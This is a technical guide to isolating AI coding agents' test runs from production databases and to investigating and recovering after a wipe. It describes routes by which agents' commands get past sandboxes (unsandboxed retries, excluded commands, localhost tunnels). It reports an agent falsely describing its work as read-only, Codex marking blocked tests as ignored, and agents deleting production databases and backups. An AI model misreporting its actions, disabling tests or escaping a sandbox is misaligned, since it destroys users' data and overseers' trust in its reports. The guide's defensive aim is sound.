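Read-only access is useful for investigating a problem but not for running an ordinary test suite, which has to create records. The restriction must come from the account's permissions, because any program can switch off PostgreSQL's setting for read-only sessions. Even a properly restricted account can slow the site with a heavy query.

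Sundarani recommends a hosted alternative to the container. `npx create-db@latest --json` creates a temporary PostgreSQL database without Docker or an account, and the service deletes it after 72 hours. However, the tests need an outbound internet connection to reach the database.

### Testing on branches: Consort

A database branch is a disposable copy that shares storage with the original until either changes, so creating a branch takes about as long for a large database as for a small one. *Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes a Databricks framework that runs an agent's whole cycle of writing and passing tests on such branches.

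In Consort, an ordinary program rather than a model controls the process. It creates a branch for each unit of work and deletes it at the end. Each verification of the code gets its own new branch, so nothing is left over from the previous run. Consort flags any attempt by the agent to delete or weaken an approved test, and it records a pass only when the test runner reports one.

Deleting the branch replaces the reset, which is the most useful part of this design for preventing leaks. The suite no longer needs a fixture that drops or empties tables, so a wrong address would do much less harm.

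Hartman's claim that Consort produces better code is a hypothesis, preregistered for an experiment that hasn't been run. The evidence on the speed and cost of branches, and on the defects they catch, is in an unpublished paper under anonymous review. Hartman compares Consort with four rival frameworks by their features, without measuring results, and acknowledges a conflict of interest, having built one of the tools.

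Hartman also writes that a branch inherits the original's access and masking rules, and concludes that this makes testing on real data acceptable in regulated fields. That depends on the rules being complete. If no rule masks the column that holds delivery notes, for example, the branch contains customers' real notes, which can end up in the test output. Hartman reports no audit or measurement of this risk.

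A production branch also copies things that can act on the outside world. If the shop's receipt queue is a database table, a worker connected to the branch may send receipts to real customers. The branch may accept the same passwords as production, which undoes step 5. The branch will also have the `production` marker, and a script that corrects the marker must not connect to the original database by mistake.

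A separate program should create the branch, mask the data, clear the queues, change the passwords and set the marker, in that order. It should stop if the branch's address matches the original's. The agent should receive the branch's address only after the program has completed these steps. The agent shouldn't have the token that creates branches, because that token may also be able to delete the original.

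### What agents' sandboxes allow by default

The table below gives the documented defaults for Claude Code and Codex on a developer's machine. Docker Sandboxes is a virtual machine in which Claude Code or another agent can run.

| Question | Claude Code | Codex | Docker Sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer starts the agent in it |
| Do commands receive the terminal's variables? | Yes | Yes | No, only those the developer passes in |
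| Can they reach programs on the laptop's local ports? | Not directly | No | No |
| Can they connect to outside hosts? | Only after approval | No | Yes, within a network policy |

The Claude Code column describes the sandbox once the user has turned it on. Anthropic states that the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to withhold, so the tests receive a production password set in the terminal's environment variables unless someone lists that variable. Sandboxed commands can also read almost every file on the computer, including most credential files.

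Codex can filter out variables whose names contain `KEY`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN`, but OpenAI's sample configuration shows that this filter is off by default. It wouldn't catch `DATABASE_URL` or `PGPASSWORD` anyway. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* explains how to start from nothing instead:

```toml
allow_login_shell = false

[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "none"
set = { PATH = "/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin", DATABASE_URL = "postgresql://none@db.invalid/none" }
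```

The first line matters because a login shell reads startup files that may set the variables again. The database address deliberately uses a name ending in `.invalid`, which never resolves. The real test address is in the Compose file, so an agent that runs `pytest` directly gets a connection error. If the configuration also has a list of variables to include, `DATABASE_URL` must be on it, because that list can remove values from `set`.

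In Claude Code, the same dead address can go in the `env` block of a settings file, where it replaces the value inherited from the shell. The block changes only the variables it lists, so it's also worth starting Claude Code from a terminal without live credentials.

According to the University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai*, Docker Sandboxes has its own private copy of Docker and can't see the laptop's containers. It includes the project's working folder, along with any .env file in it.

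The cloud version of Codex works in two phases. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts have full internet access, while the agent that runs afterward has none by default. Setup scripts can also use the cloud environment's secrets, which OpenAI removes before the agent starts. A setup script that runs migrations or tests could therefore reach production before the agent's restrictions apply.

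### How a sandbox that protects files can admit a database

A sandbox that blocks every write outside the project folder can't stop a test from erasing a production table. The test process sends a request over the network, and the database server deletes its own files, so no file on the laptop changes. Anthropic describes file isolation and network isolation as independent layers, and users can allow network access while file isolation stays in place.

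Claude Code's sandbox sends network traffic through a proxy that most database drivers ignore, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. This protects production, but it also cuts off the test database, so developers usually open up the sandbox to get their tests working.

On macOS, the documented remedy is the `network.allowLocalBinding` setting, which lets commands connect to any port on `localhost`, including one that tunnels to production. On Linux, the setting has no effect, and the remedy is to list the test command under `excludedCommands`, which runs it outside the sandbox with the user's full access.

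The agent can also leave the sandbox without a change to the settings. When a command fails inside it, Claude Code may try the command again outside. If the user has a rule that allows `pytest` without a prompt, the same rule approves the second attempt. Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if the sandbox can't start. These settings prevent both:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
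    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

They don't cancel entries in `excludedCommands`, which someone has to review separately.

In Codex, turning on network access allows connections to any host unless the user also enables `network_proxy`. A list of allowed domains gives no protection while that feature is off. With it on, Codex blocks local and private addresses by default. An exception for `localhost` seems to cover every port, because OpenAI's *Permissions* states that Codex strips port numbers from these rules. An exception made for the test database would then also allow connections to a tunnel on another local port.

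Claude Code can also mask a credential, so that commands receive a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved hosts. A test with a masked live payment key can therefore still charge a card. The right option for tests is `deny`, which removes the variable.

Putting the test database inside the same boundary as the tests, as the Compose file does, is safer because neither needs an exception. The agent still needs permission to run Docker, which Claude Code's sandbox doesn't support. Excluding `docker compose` from the sandbox is acceptable if the aim is to prevent accidents, but an agent that can edit the Compose file can give a container access to anything on the laptop. Running the whole agent in a virtual machine with its own Docker avoids this. On Linux, a sandboxed script can also start PostgreSQL itself, run the tests and then stop the server, because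 a command can reach servers that it started.

### Running 400 tests with the network closed

Before relying on the closed network, someone should confirm that it is closed. This command tries to open a connection from the tests' container to the production database at 10.0.4.7, without logging in or sending a query:

```
docker compose -f compose.test.yaml run --rm tests python -c \
  'import socket; socket.create_connection(("10.0.4.7", 5432), 3); print("open")'
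```

The command should end in an error. With `"db"` in place of the address, it should print `open`. Without that second result, the error might only mean that the command was wrong. In Claude Code, the agent has to run such a check itself, because commands that the user types at the Claude Code prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

Suppose the shop's suite has 400 tests. With the network open, 399 pass. With it closed, 383 pass and 17 fail. The figures are illustrative:

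| Failed tests | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | They fetch exchange rates from a public website | Use recorded responses |
| 4 | They download a browser the first time they run | Install it when building the image |
| 3 | A mock misses its target, so the code calls the real mail provider | Correct the mock and check the number of calls |
| 2 | The reporting code ignores `DATABASE_URL` and connects to 10.0.4.7 | Remove the built-in address and find out what earlier runs did |
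| 1 | It expects "connection refused" but gets "network unreachable" | Accept either error |
| 1 | It also fails with the network open | Fix it as an ordinary bug |

Ten of the 17 failures come from blocking harmless downloads. Someone who looked at only the first few failures might conclude that the suite needs the internet and reopen the network. That would also let five tests reach real systems again, including two that connect to production.

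The 383 passing tests also need checking, because code that reports usage statistics often ignores errors. A test can therefore try to contact a real server, fail to connect and still pass. On Linux, `strace -f -e trace=connect pytest` lists every attempted connection, although a failed name lookup appears only as a connection to the name server. For Codex on macOS, `codex sandbox macos --log-denials pytest` reports what the sandbox blocked. If five passing tests in this example tried to send statistics, then 21 tests attempted an outside connection, including 16 of the failing tests.

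Test plugins that block the network inside Python are a weaker check. PostgreSQL's libpq is written in C and opens its connections outside Python, so such a plugin doesn't block them.

An agent shouldn't decide alone what to do about the failures. *feat: experimental env var* describes what happened when a developer used Codex to work on Codex itself. The sandbox correctly blocked two tests that started a small local web server, and Codex sometimes tried to mark them as ignored, which would have disabled them for everyone. The developer added an environment variable that is set when the sandbox has blocked network access, so tests can check it and skip themselves. But a skipped test gives no evidence about where it connects. The totals should still add up to 400, with a reason for every skip.

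### Planting fake credentials

The closed-network run shows which tests try to connect, but not which credentials they would use. Fake credentials can help identify those. Canarytokens, a free service, issues AWS keys that grant no access and sends an alert when anything tries to use them.

The check works best in a copy of the project on a machine with no live credentials. Each place the tests shouldn't read gets a different fake credential, so that an alert identifies which place leaked: one in the terminal's environment variables, one in .env and one in the AWS profile in the home folder. For a database, the fake can be a connection string for a spare PostgreSQL server that logs connections.

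This run needs the network open, at least to Amazon, because a blocked request can't set off an alert. It should come after the closed-network run, once someone has dealt with the tests that call real services. It's also important to use each fake once on purpose and wait for its alert, which may take several minutes, because otherwise a run without alerts could mean that the alerts don't work.

No alert means that nothing used the key during that run. The tests may still have loaded it, and a test that runs only before releases may use it later. If there is an alert, a test may have used the key, or the agent may have found it and tried it.

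### Confirming that the suite refuses an unmarked database

The test setup should stop when the database has no `test` marker. Nobody should try this on production. A second, unmarked database on the disposable server works just as well:

```sh
compose() { docker compose -f compose.test.yaml "$@"; }

compose exec db createdb -U shop_test unmarked
compose exec db psql -U shop_test -d unmarked \
  -c 'CREATE TABLE keep_me AS SELECT 42 AS n'
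compose run --rm \
  -e DATABASE_URL=postgresql://shop_test:only-for-tests@db/unmarked tests
compose exec db psql -U shop_test -d unmarked -tAc 'SELECT n FROM keep_me'
```

The third command should print the refusal message and run no tests, and the last should print 42. If the refusal appears but the table is gone, a fixture erased the data before the check ran. If the table is still there but no refusal appeared, the suite probably didn't use the address and connected to another database.

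The same test is worth repeating with the marker set to `production`. All these checks need repeating after changes to the settings, the test setup or the agent. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, for example, a project's settings could re-enable the retry outside the sandbox after the user had disabled it.

### Are isolated tests too slow or unrealistic?

Isolation often makes tests faster. Suppose each of the 400 tests sends 50 queries. If each query to a shared server has a network delay of 20 milliseconds, the suite waits 400 seconds in total. A database on the same machine, with a delay of 0.2 milliseconds, reduces that to four seconds. Starting the container adds a few seconds once per session.

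A project with as many migrations as Zabriskie has can build its tables once and save the result as a template, which PostgreSQL copies with `CREATE DATABASE ... TEMPLATE`. The template needs rebuilding only when the migrations change.

The complaint about realism is stronger. Invented customers rarely have names in three alphabets, orders in a discontinued currency or ten years of inconsistent addresses. Hartman proposes running even the quick, frequent tests on production-shaped data. That may catch more bugs, but the published evidence doesn't yet show it, and it would give every run access to customers' data. Hartman also accepts that Consort's extra machinery isn't worthwhile for a throwaway prototype.

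The shop can get most of the realism with far fewer runs on real data. The agent's 30 runs in an afternoon use the container. When a change is ready, an automated job that the agent can't control runs the suite once on a masked branch and gives the agent only the names of any failing tests. If a test fails because of an unusual record, a developer adds an invented record with the same quirk to the container's test data, so the agent's next run can catch the bug.

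## Finding out what happened after a test run reaches production

The agent's test output can look normal even when the run has reached real systems, so the first sign usually appears in production, and a customer may be the first to notice it.

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Tables are empty or hold only rows from the past few minutes | A fixture erased them |
| Returning customers get new accounts | The table of users is empty |
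| New orders are numbered from 1 | The suite rebuilt the tables |
| Live data includes "Test User" or addresses at `example.com` | Tests committed their own rows |
| Customers get unexpected receipts or several identical charges | An integration test used live keys |

After a returning user got a new account at Wisp, staff searched the application logs for a mass deletion and checked recent releases and scheduled jobs, but found nothing. The command had run on a developer's machine and never passed through the application.

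If a site appears empty, a bad release may have connected it to an empty test database while the real one is intact. Someone should check which server the site is using before restoring anything.

### The first four steps

1. **Stop the agent and everything it started.** Pytest runs its cleanup after Ctrl-C, so `kill -9` is safer for the test process. Background workers and test runners that start again after every edit need stopping too. If the agent keeps running, it may try to repair the database and destroy evidence.

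2. **Revoke the credential at the service that accepts it.** Deleting a password from .env doesn't affect programs that have already read it. In PostgreSQL, blocking an account's logins also leaves its open sessions connected, so an administrator has to end those separately, using a different account:

   ```sql
   SELECT * FROM pg_stat_activity;   -- save this output first
   ALTER ROLE shop_owner NOLOGIN;
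   SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity
   WHERE usename = 'shop_owner';
   ```

The first line shows each client's address and latest query, but if a client connected through a tunnel, it shows the tunnel's address. Ending a session rolls back its open transaction, so this step can save data if the suite hasn't committed yet. It also takes the site offline if the site uses the same account. An outage is usually better than letting customers keep ordering from an empty database, which creates records that someone has to merge later.

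3. **Preserve the logs.** This means copying the agent's transcripts, the .env files, the database server's log and the table statistics described below. Someone should also pause the automatic deletion of old backups, and the next scheduled backup if it would replace the last good one with a copy of the empty database.

4. **Measure the loss before restoring.** Counting the rows in each important table, with their earliest and latest creation times, shows what is missing. The restored copy should go on a new server, so that the damaged database remains available for comparison.

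Wisp's checklist for the first ten minutes starts with counting rows and has no step for stopping the agent or revoking its access. It works as a guide to investigation, but a team that follows only this checklist could leave the agent connected while they count rows.

### Deleted, truncated or rebuilt tables

A suite can empty a PostgreSQL table by deleting its rows, truncating it, or dropping and rebuilding it. Each leaves different traces, which help identify the code responsible. This query collects most of them:

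```sql
SELECT c.relname, c.oid, c.relfilenode, c.reltuples,
       s.n_tup_ins, s.n_tup_del
FROM pg_class c JOIN pg_stat_user_tables s ON s.relid = c.oid
ORDER BY c.relname;
```

Suppose the online shop's `orders` table has received 61,000 rows over its life and lost 1,000 to ordinary deletions. A test run then empties it, and customers place three new orders. The figures are illustrative:

| Column | Rows deleted | Table truncated | Table dropped and rebuilt |
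|---|---|---|---|
| `oid`, the table's permanent number | 16412 | 16412 | 94107 |
| `relfilenode`, the number of its file on disk | 16412 | 94107 | 94107 |
| `reltuples`, a rough row count | 60,000 at first | -1 | -1 |
| `n_tup_ins`, rows ever inserted | 61,003 | 61,003 | 3 |
| `n_tup_del`, rows ever deleted | 61,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

A **row estimate** of -1 can mean that a table is new or that it has been truncated. According to PostgreSQL's *pg_class* documentation, -1 means that the table has not yet been vacuumed (cleared of deleted rows) or analyzed (to collect statistics), both of which PostgreSQL normally does automatically. But according to its source code, PostgreSQL also sets the estimate to -1 when it gives a table a new file, as truncation does. Wisp found -1 for every important table and wrongly called this unambiguous evidence that the tables were new.

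The value can also be -1 on a table that nobody has touched. Pryzby (2023), in *pg15*, found that this was normal after an upgrade to version 15, and that a later vacuum could leave the -1 in place. The -1 can also disappear, since Lane (2020), in *Redefine pg_class.reltuples to be -1 before the first VACUUM or ANALYZE*, explains that VACUUM or ANALYZE changes it to 0 if the table is empty. After a mass deletion, an automatic vacuum will soon replace the old estimate of 60,000.

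Wisp also took a near-zero deletion counter (`n_tup_del`) as confirmation that the tables had been dropped, but truncation produces the same reading. *BUG #8681* (Chakkarwar, 2013) reported this as a fault. The PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane replied that it was intended, because counting the rows would require reading the whole table, which truncation exists to avoid. The insertion counter is more useful here because truncating a table doesn't reset it, but dropping and rebuilding the table does.

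A high deletion count can overstate how much data was lost. PostgreSQL counts deletions even if the transaction is later rolled back, so tests that use rollback can raise the count without removing anything.

Both counters return to zero after a crash, a start from a base backup or a point-in-time restore (PostgreSQL, *The Cumulative Statistics System*). An administrator can also reset them by hand. PostgreSQL 19, released in November 2026, records the time of each table's last manual reset (Paquier, 2025, *Add stats_reset to pg_stat_all_{tables,indexes} and related views*). The server log records crashes.

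Table and file numbers distinguish truncation from rebuilding better than the counters do, and a crash doesn't reset them. PostgreSQL's *Database File Layout* states that truncation changes a table's file number but not its table number. A low table number with a high file number therefore suggests truncation, while two high numbers suggest a new table. Some routine maintenance also changes the file number, so it is best to compare against numbers saved before the incident, such as those in a physical backup, which copies the server's files.

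**Migration records.** Prisma lists the migrations it has run in a table called `_prisma_migrations`. Wisp found that this table no longer existed, which suggested that the whole structure had been reset. The table can also exist after a reset, because a suite that rebuilds the database by running its migrations creates it again. In that case, the migration dates will all fall within the same few seconds or minutes. Wisp looked for the table in `information_schema.tables`, which lists only tables the current account can access, so a restricted account could fail to find the table even if it exists.

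A PostgreSQL database can contain several schemas, or named groups of tables. Because a schema that Prisma didn't manage survived, Wisp concluded that only a Prisma command could have been responsible. The surviving schema rules out a dropped database, but not every other cause. A fixture containing `DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE` would normally leave other schemas intact too, as would a command run from an account without permission to change them.

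Wisp was right about what had happened, mainly because the missing migration table matched the recorded command. The row estimate and the deletion counter would have looked the same if a fixture had truncated every table.

### Matching a command to the damage

Wisp next searched the project and its worktrees for a way someone could have reached production, and found the forgotten .env file. The automated release process could run only two Prisma commands, neither of which resets a database, and the cloud provider's logs showed no restore or maintenance at the time. The remaining explanation was a command run from a developer's machine.

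Claude Code had saved nearly 2,000 session transcripts. Staff searched them for destructive Prisma commands and found one file last modified during the incident. That transcript recorded the command at 14:32:39 UTC. The earliest new user record in the database was from 14:33:51, 72 seconds later.

The search pattern Wisp published wouldn't find that command. It includes `migrate reset` and `--accept-data-loss`, but not `migrate diff` or `shadow-database-url`, so the file must have matched on other text in the session. A wider search is safer:

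```
grep -rlE 'migrate (diff|reset|dev)|db push|shadow-database|pytest|artisan test|npm test' \
  ~/.claude/projects
```

The 72-second gap is consistent with the command causing the wipe, but doesn't prove it. The new account shows only that the old one was missing by 14:33:51. If nobody had logged in earlier that afternoon, the table could have been empty for hours. To find the earliest time the wipe could have happened, investigators need the last evidence that the old data existed, such as a page that displayed a customer's past orders at 14:31. They also need to compare the two clocks, because a laptop may be a minute off or record local time.

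At Wisp, the transcript contained the destructive command. After a leaked test run, the transcript may contain only `pytest`, because the harness records what the agent typed but not the SQL that the fixtures sent. That SQL is in the database server's logs only if the team has arranged to keep it. PostgreSQL doesn't log ordinary statements by default. Setting `log_statement = 'ddl'` records every dropped table, and `mod` also records truncations and deletions. `log_connections` records where each client connected from.

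Without those settings, the write-ahead log may help. PostgreSQL writes every change to this log before applying it to the data files, and a tool called `pg_waldump` prints the entries. This command finds transactions that removed a table's file:

```
pg_waldump --rmgr=Transaction LOGFILE | grep 'rels:'
```

Each line gives a transaction number, a time and the removed files. If a removed file has the `orders` table's old number, that transaction dropped or truncated the table. Many hosting providers don't give customers access to these files, so a customer may have to ask support.

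### Why the agent's own summary is weak evidence

At Wisp, the same transcript contained both the agent's report that its work was read-only and the command that disproved it.

After an incident, people often ask the agent why it did something. Jer Crane did this after the PocketOS deletion, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *wipe your own code now with agentic ai*. The model writes an answer that fits the conversation so far, so an admission of fault is no more reliable than a denial. The model has no separate record of what the test process did, and its explanation may repeat an earlier wrong conclusion.

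The harness records each command when the agent runs it, which makes the transcript much better evidence. But the transcript is an ordinary file in the user's home folder, and an agent that can run shell commands can normally change or delete it, so Wisp goes too far in calling it immutable. It's worth copying the file to another machine early. The transcript also has gaps. Wisp's shows the variable `$PROD` but not the address it contained, which someone had to find in the .env file.

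An agent can still help search thousands of transcripts. It should work on copies in a new session, without production credentials, and cite the file and time for each finding so that a person can check it.

### Choosing how to recover

| Damage | Usual remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lost rows, with a backup and a complete log | Restore to just before the first destructive transaction | Changes made since then need merging |
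| Lost rows, with only a nightly backup | Restore it, then re-enter later records from other systems | Anything that existed only in the database |
| Lost rows and no backup | Rebuild from payments, emails, exports and search indexes | Often a great deal |
| Test rows among real ones | Compare with a restored copy, then remove them | Real rows that the tests edited |
| Emails or chat messages | One short correction to the people who received them | The original message |
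| Charges or bookings | Refund or cancel through the provider | A second entry on the customer's statement |

Reversing a deletion requires a backup, as does recovering a dropped table. Wisp suggests that replaying the transaction log might reverse a deletion without one, but the log can't run backward from an empty table. Crunchy Data's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes the procedure, which restores a copy of the server's files and then replays the log forward from that copy.

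Deleted rows stay in the table's file until PostgreSQL clears them out, and specialist tools can sometimes read them. Vacuuming removes them, and even an ordinary query can, so anyone without a backup should shut the server down cleanly and copy its data folder before investigating further. Truncating or dropping a table removes the file itself.

Fercot (2023), in *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets*, stresses that the replay needs an unbroken sequence of log files. With those available, the settings on the new server might be:

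```
restore_command = 'cp /backups/wal/%f "%p"'
recovery_target_xid = '81223'
recovery_target_inclusive = off
```

The number is the ID of the destructive transaction, found with `pg_waldump`, and the last line makes the replay stop just before it. An empty file named `recovery.signal` in the data folder makes PostgreSQL start in recovery mode. If only the time is known, `recovery_target_time` can replace the last two lines. Wisp would have needed a time no later than 14:32:39. Using 14:33:51, the time of the first new account, would have restored an empty database.

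By default, PostgreSQL pauses when it reaches the recovery target so that someone can check the data. The replay can then continue to a later point but can't go back, so it's best to choose a time slightly too early.

This procedure restores every database on the server. If the test run damaged only some tables, it's simpler to restore to a temporary server and copy those tables across. Background workers should stay off until someone has checked the queue, because restored orders can trigger duplicate receipts.

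The provider's records are the right list of messages and charges to work from, because the shop's database may have lost the matching orders or never had them. If customers' personal data was destroyed or exposed, the company may be legally required to report it. In the European Union, the deadline for telling the regulator is generally 72 hours after the company becomes aware of the breach.

### A shop that loses 500 orders

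Suppose the shop takes 40 orders an hour and makes a backup at 2:00 a.m. A test run erases its tables at 2:30 p.m., and staff take the site offline at 3:15. The backup lacks the 500 orders customers placed in the 12.5 hours before the wipe. Customers placed another 30 in the 45 minutes after the wipe.

| What the shop has kept | Orders missing after the restore | Orders to merge from after the wipe |
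|---|---|---|
| The 2:00 a.m. backup | 500 | 30 |
| The backup and the log up to 2:25 p.m. | About 3 | 30 |
| The backup and the complete log | 0 | 30 |

In the middle row, the server hadn't yet copied its newest log file to the archive. That file is normally still intact on the server after a test run drops tables. Running `SELECT pg_switch_wal();` on the server before shutting it down closes the file so that PostgreSQL can archive it, which puts the shop in the situation shown in the bottom row.

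With only the nightly backup, staff have to rebuild the 500 orders. If 470 customers paid by card, the payment provider has their names and the amount and time of each payment, but perhaps not what they bought. Receipts may show that. If the other 30 paid by gift card, the shop may have no outside record of their orders except the emails.

The 30 orders placed after the wipe need care in every case. The rebuilt tables started numbering from 1, so these orders have the same numbers as the shop's oldest orders, and their customers have new accounts that duplicate the restored accounts. Someone has to give the orders new numbers and attach them to the original accounts. Restoring the backup over the damaged database would delete those 30 orders.

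### Separate storage and credentials for backups

A replica can't replace a backup, because it normally repeats the deletion of a table within seconds. A backup is of little use if the same accident can delete it. The PocketOS deletion removed the backups too, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a resulting outage of 30 hours. Madden mentions another agent that deleted an Amazon-hosted database and its snapshots.

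Storing backups separately protects them when someone deletes the server or its disk. They also need separate credentials, because a cloud token with full rights can delete a backup in another region as easily as one on the server's own disk. The safest arrangement is to keep backups in a different cloud account, where the production server can add them but can't delete or overwrite them. Credentials that allow deleting or overwriting backups should not be kept on any developer's laptop.

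The team also has to try restoring a backup before it needs one. In November 2026, PostgreSQL's developers fixed several bugs that could corrupt incremental backups, which store only what has changed since an earlier backup. Help Net Security's *PostgreSQL security update fixes 52 vulnerabilities, ends support for PostgreSQL 14* (2026) advises administrators who use incremental backups to make a new full backup after installing the update. A team that had never tried a restore might have discovered such a bug only after an agent's test run had emptied its tables.
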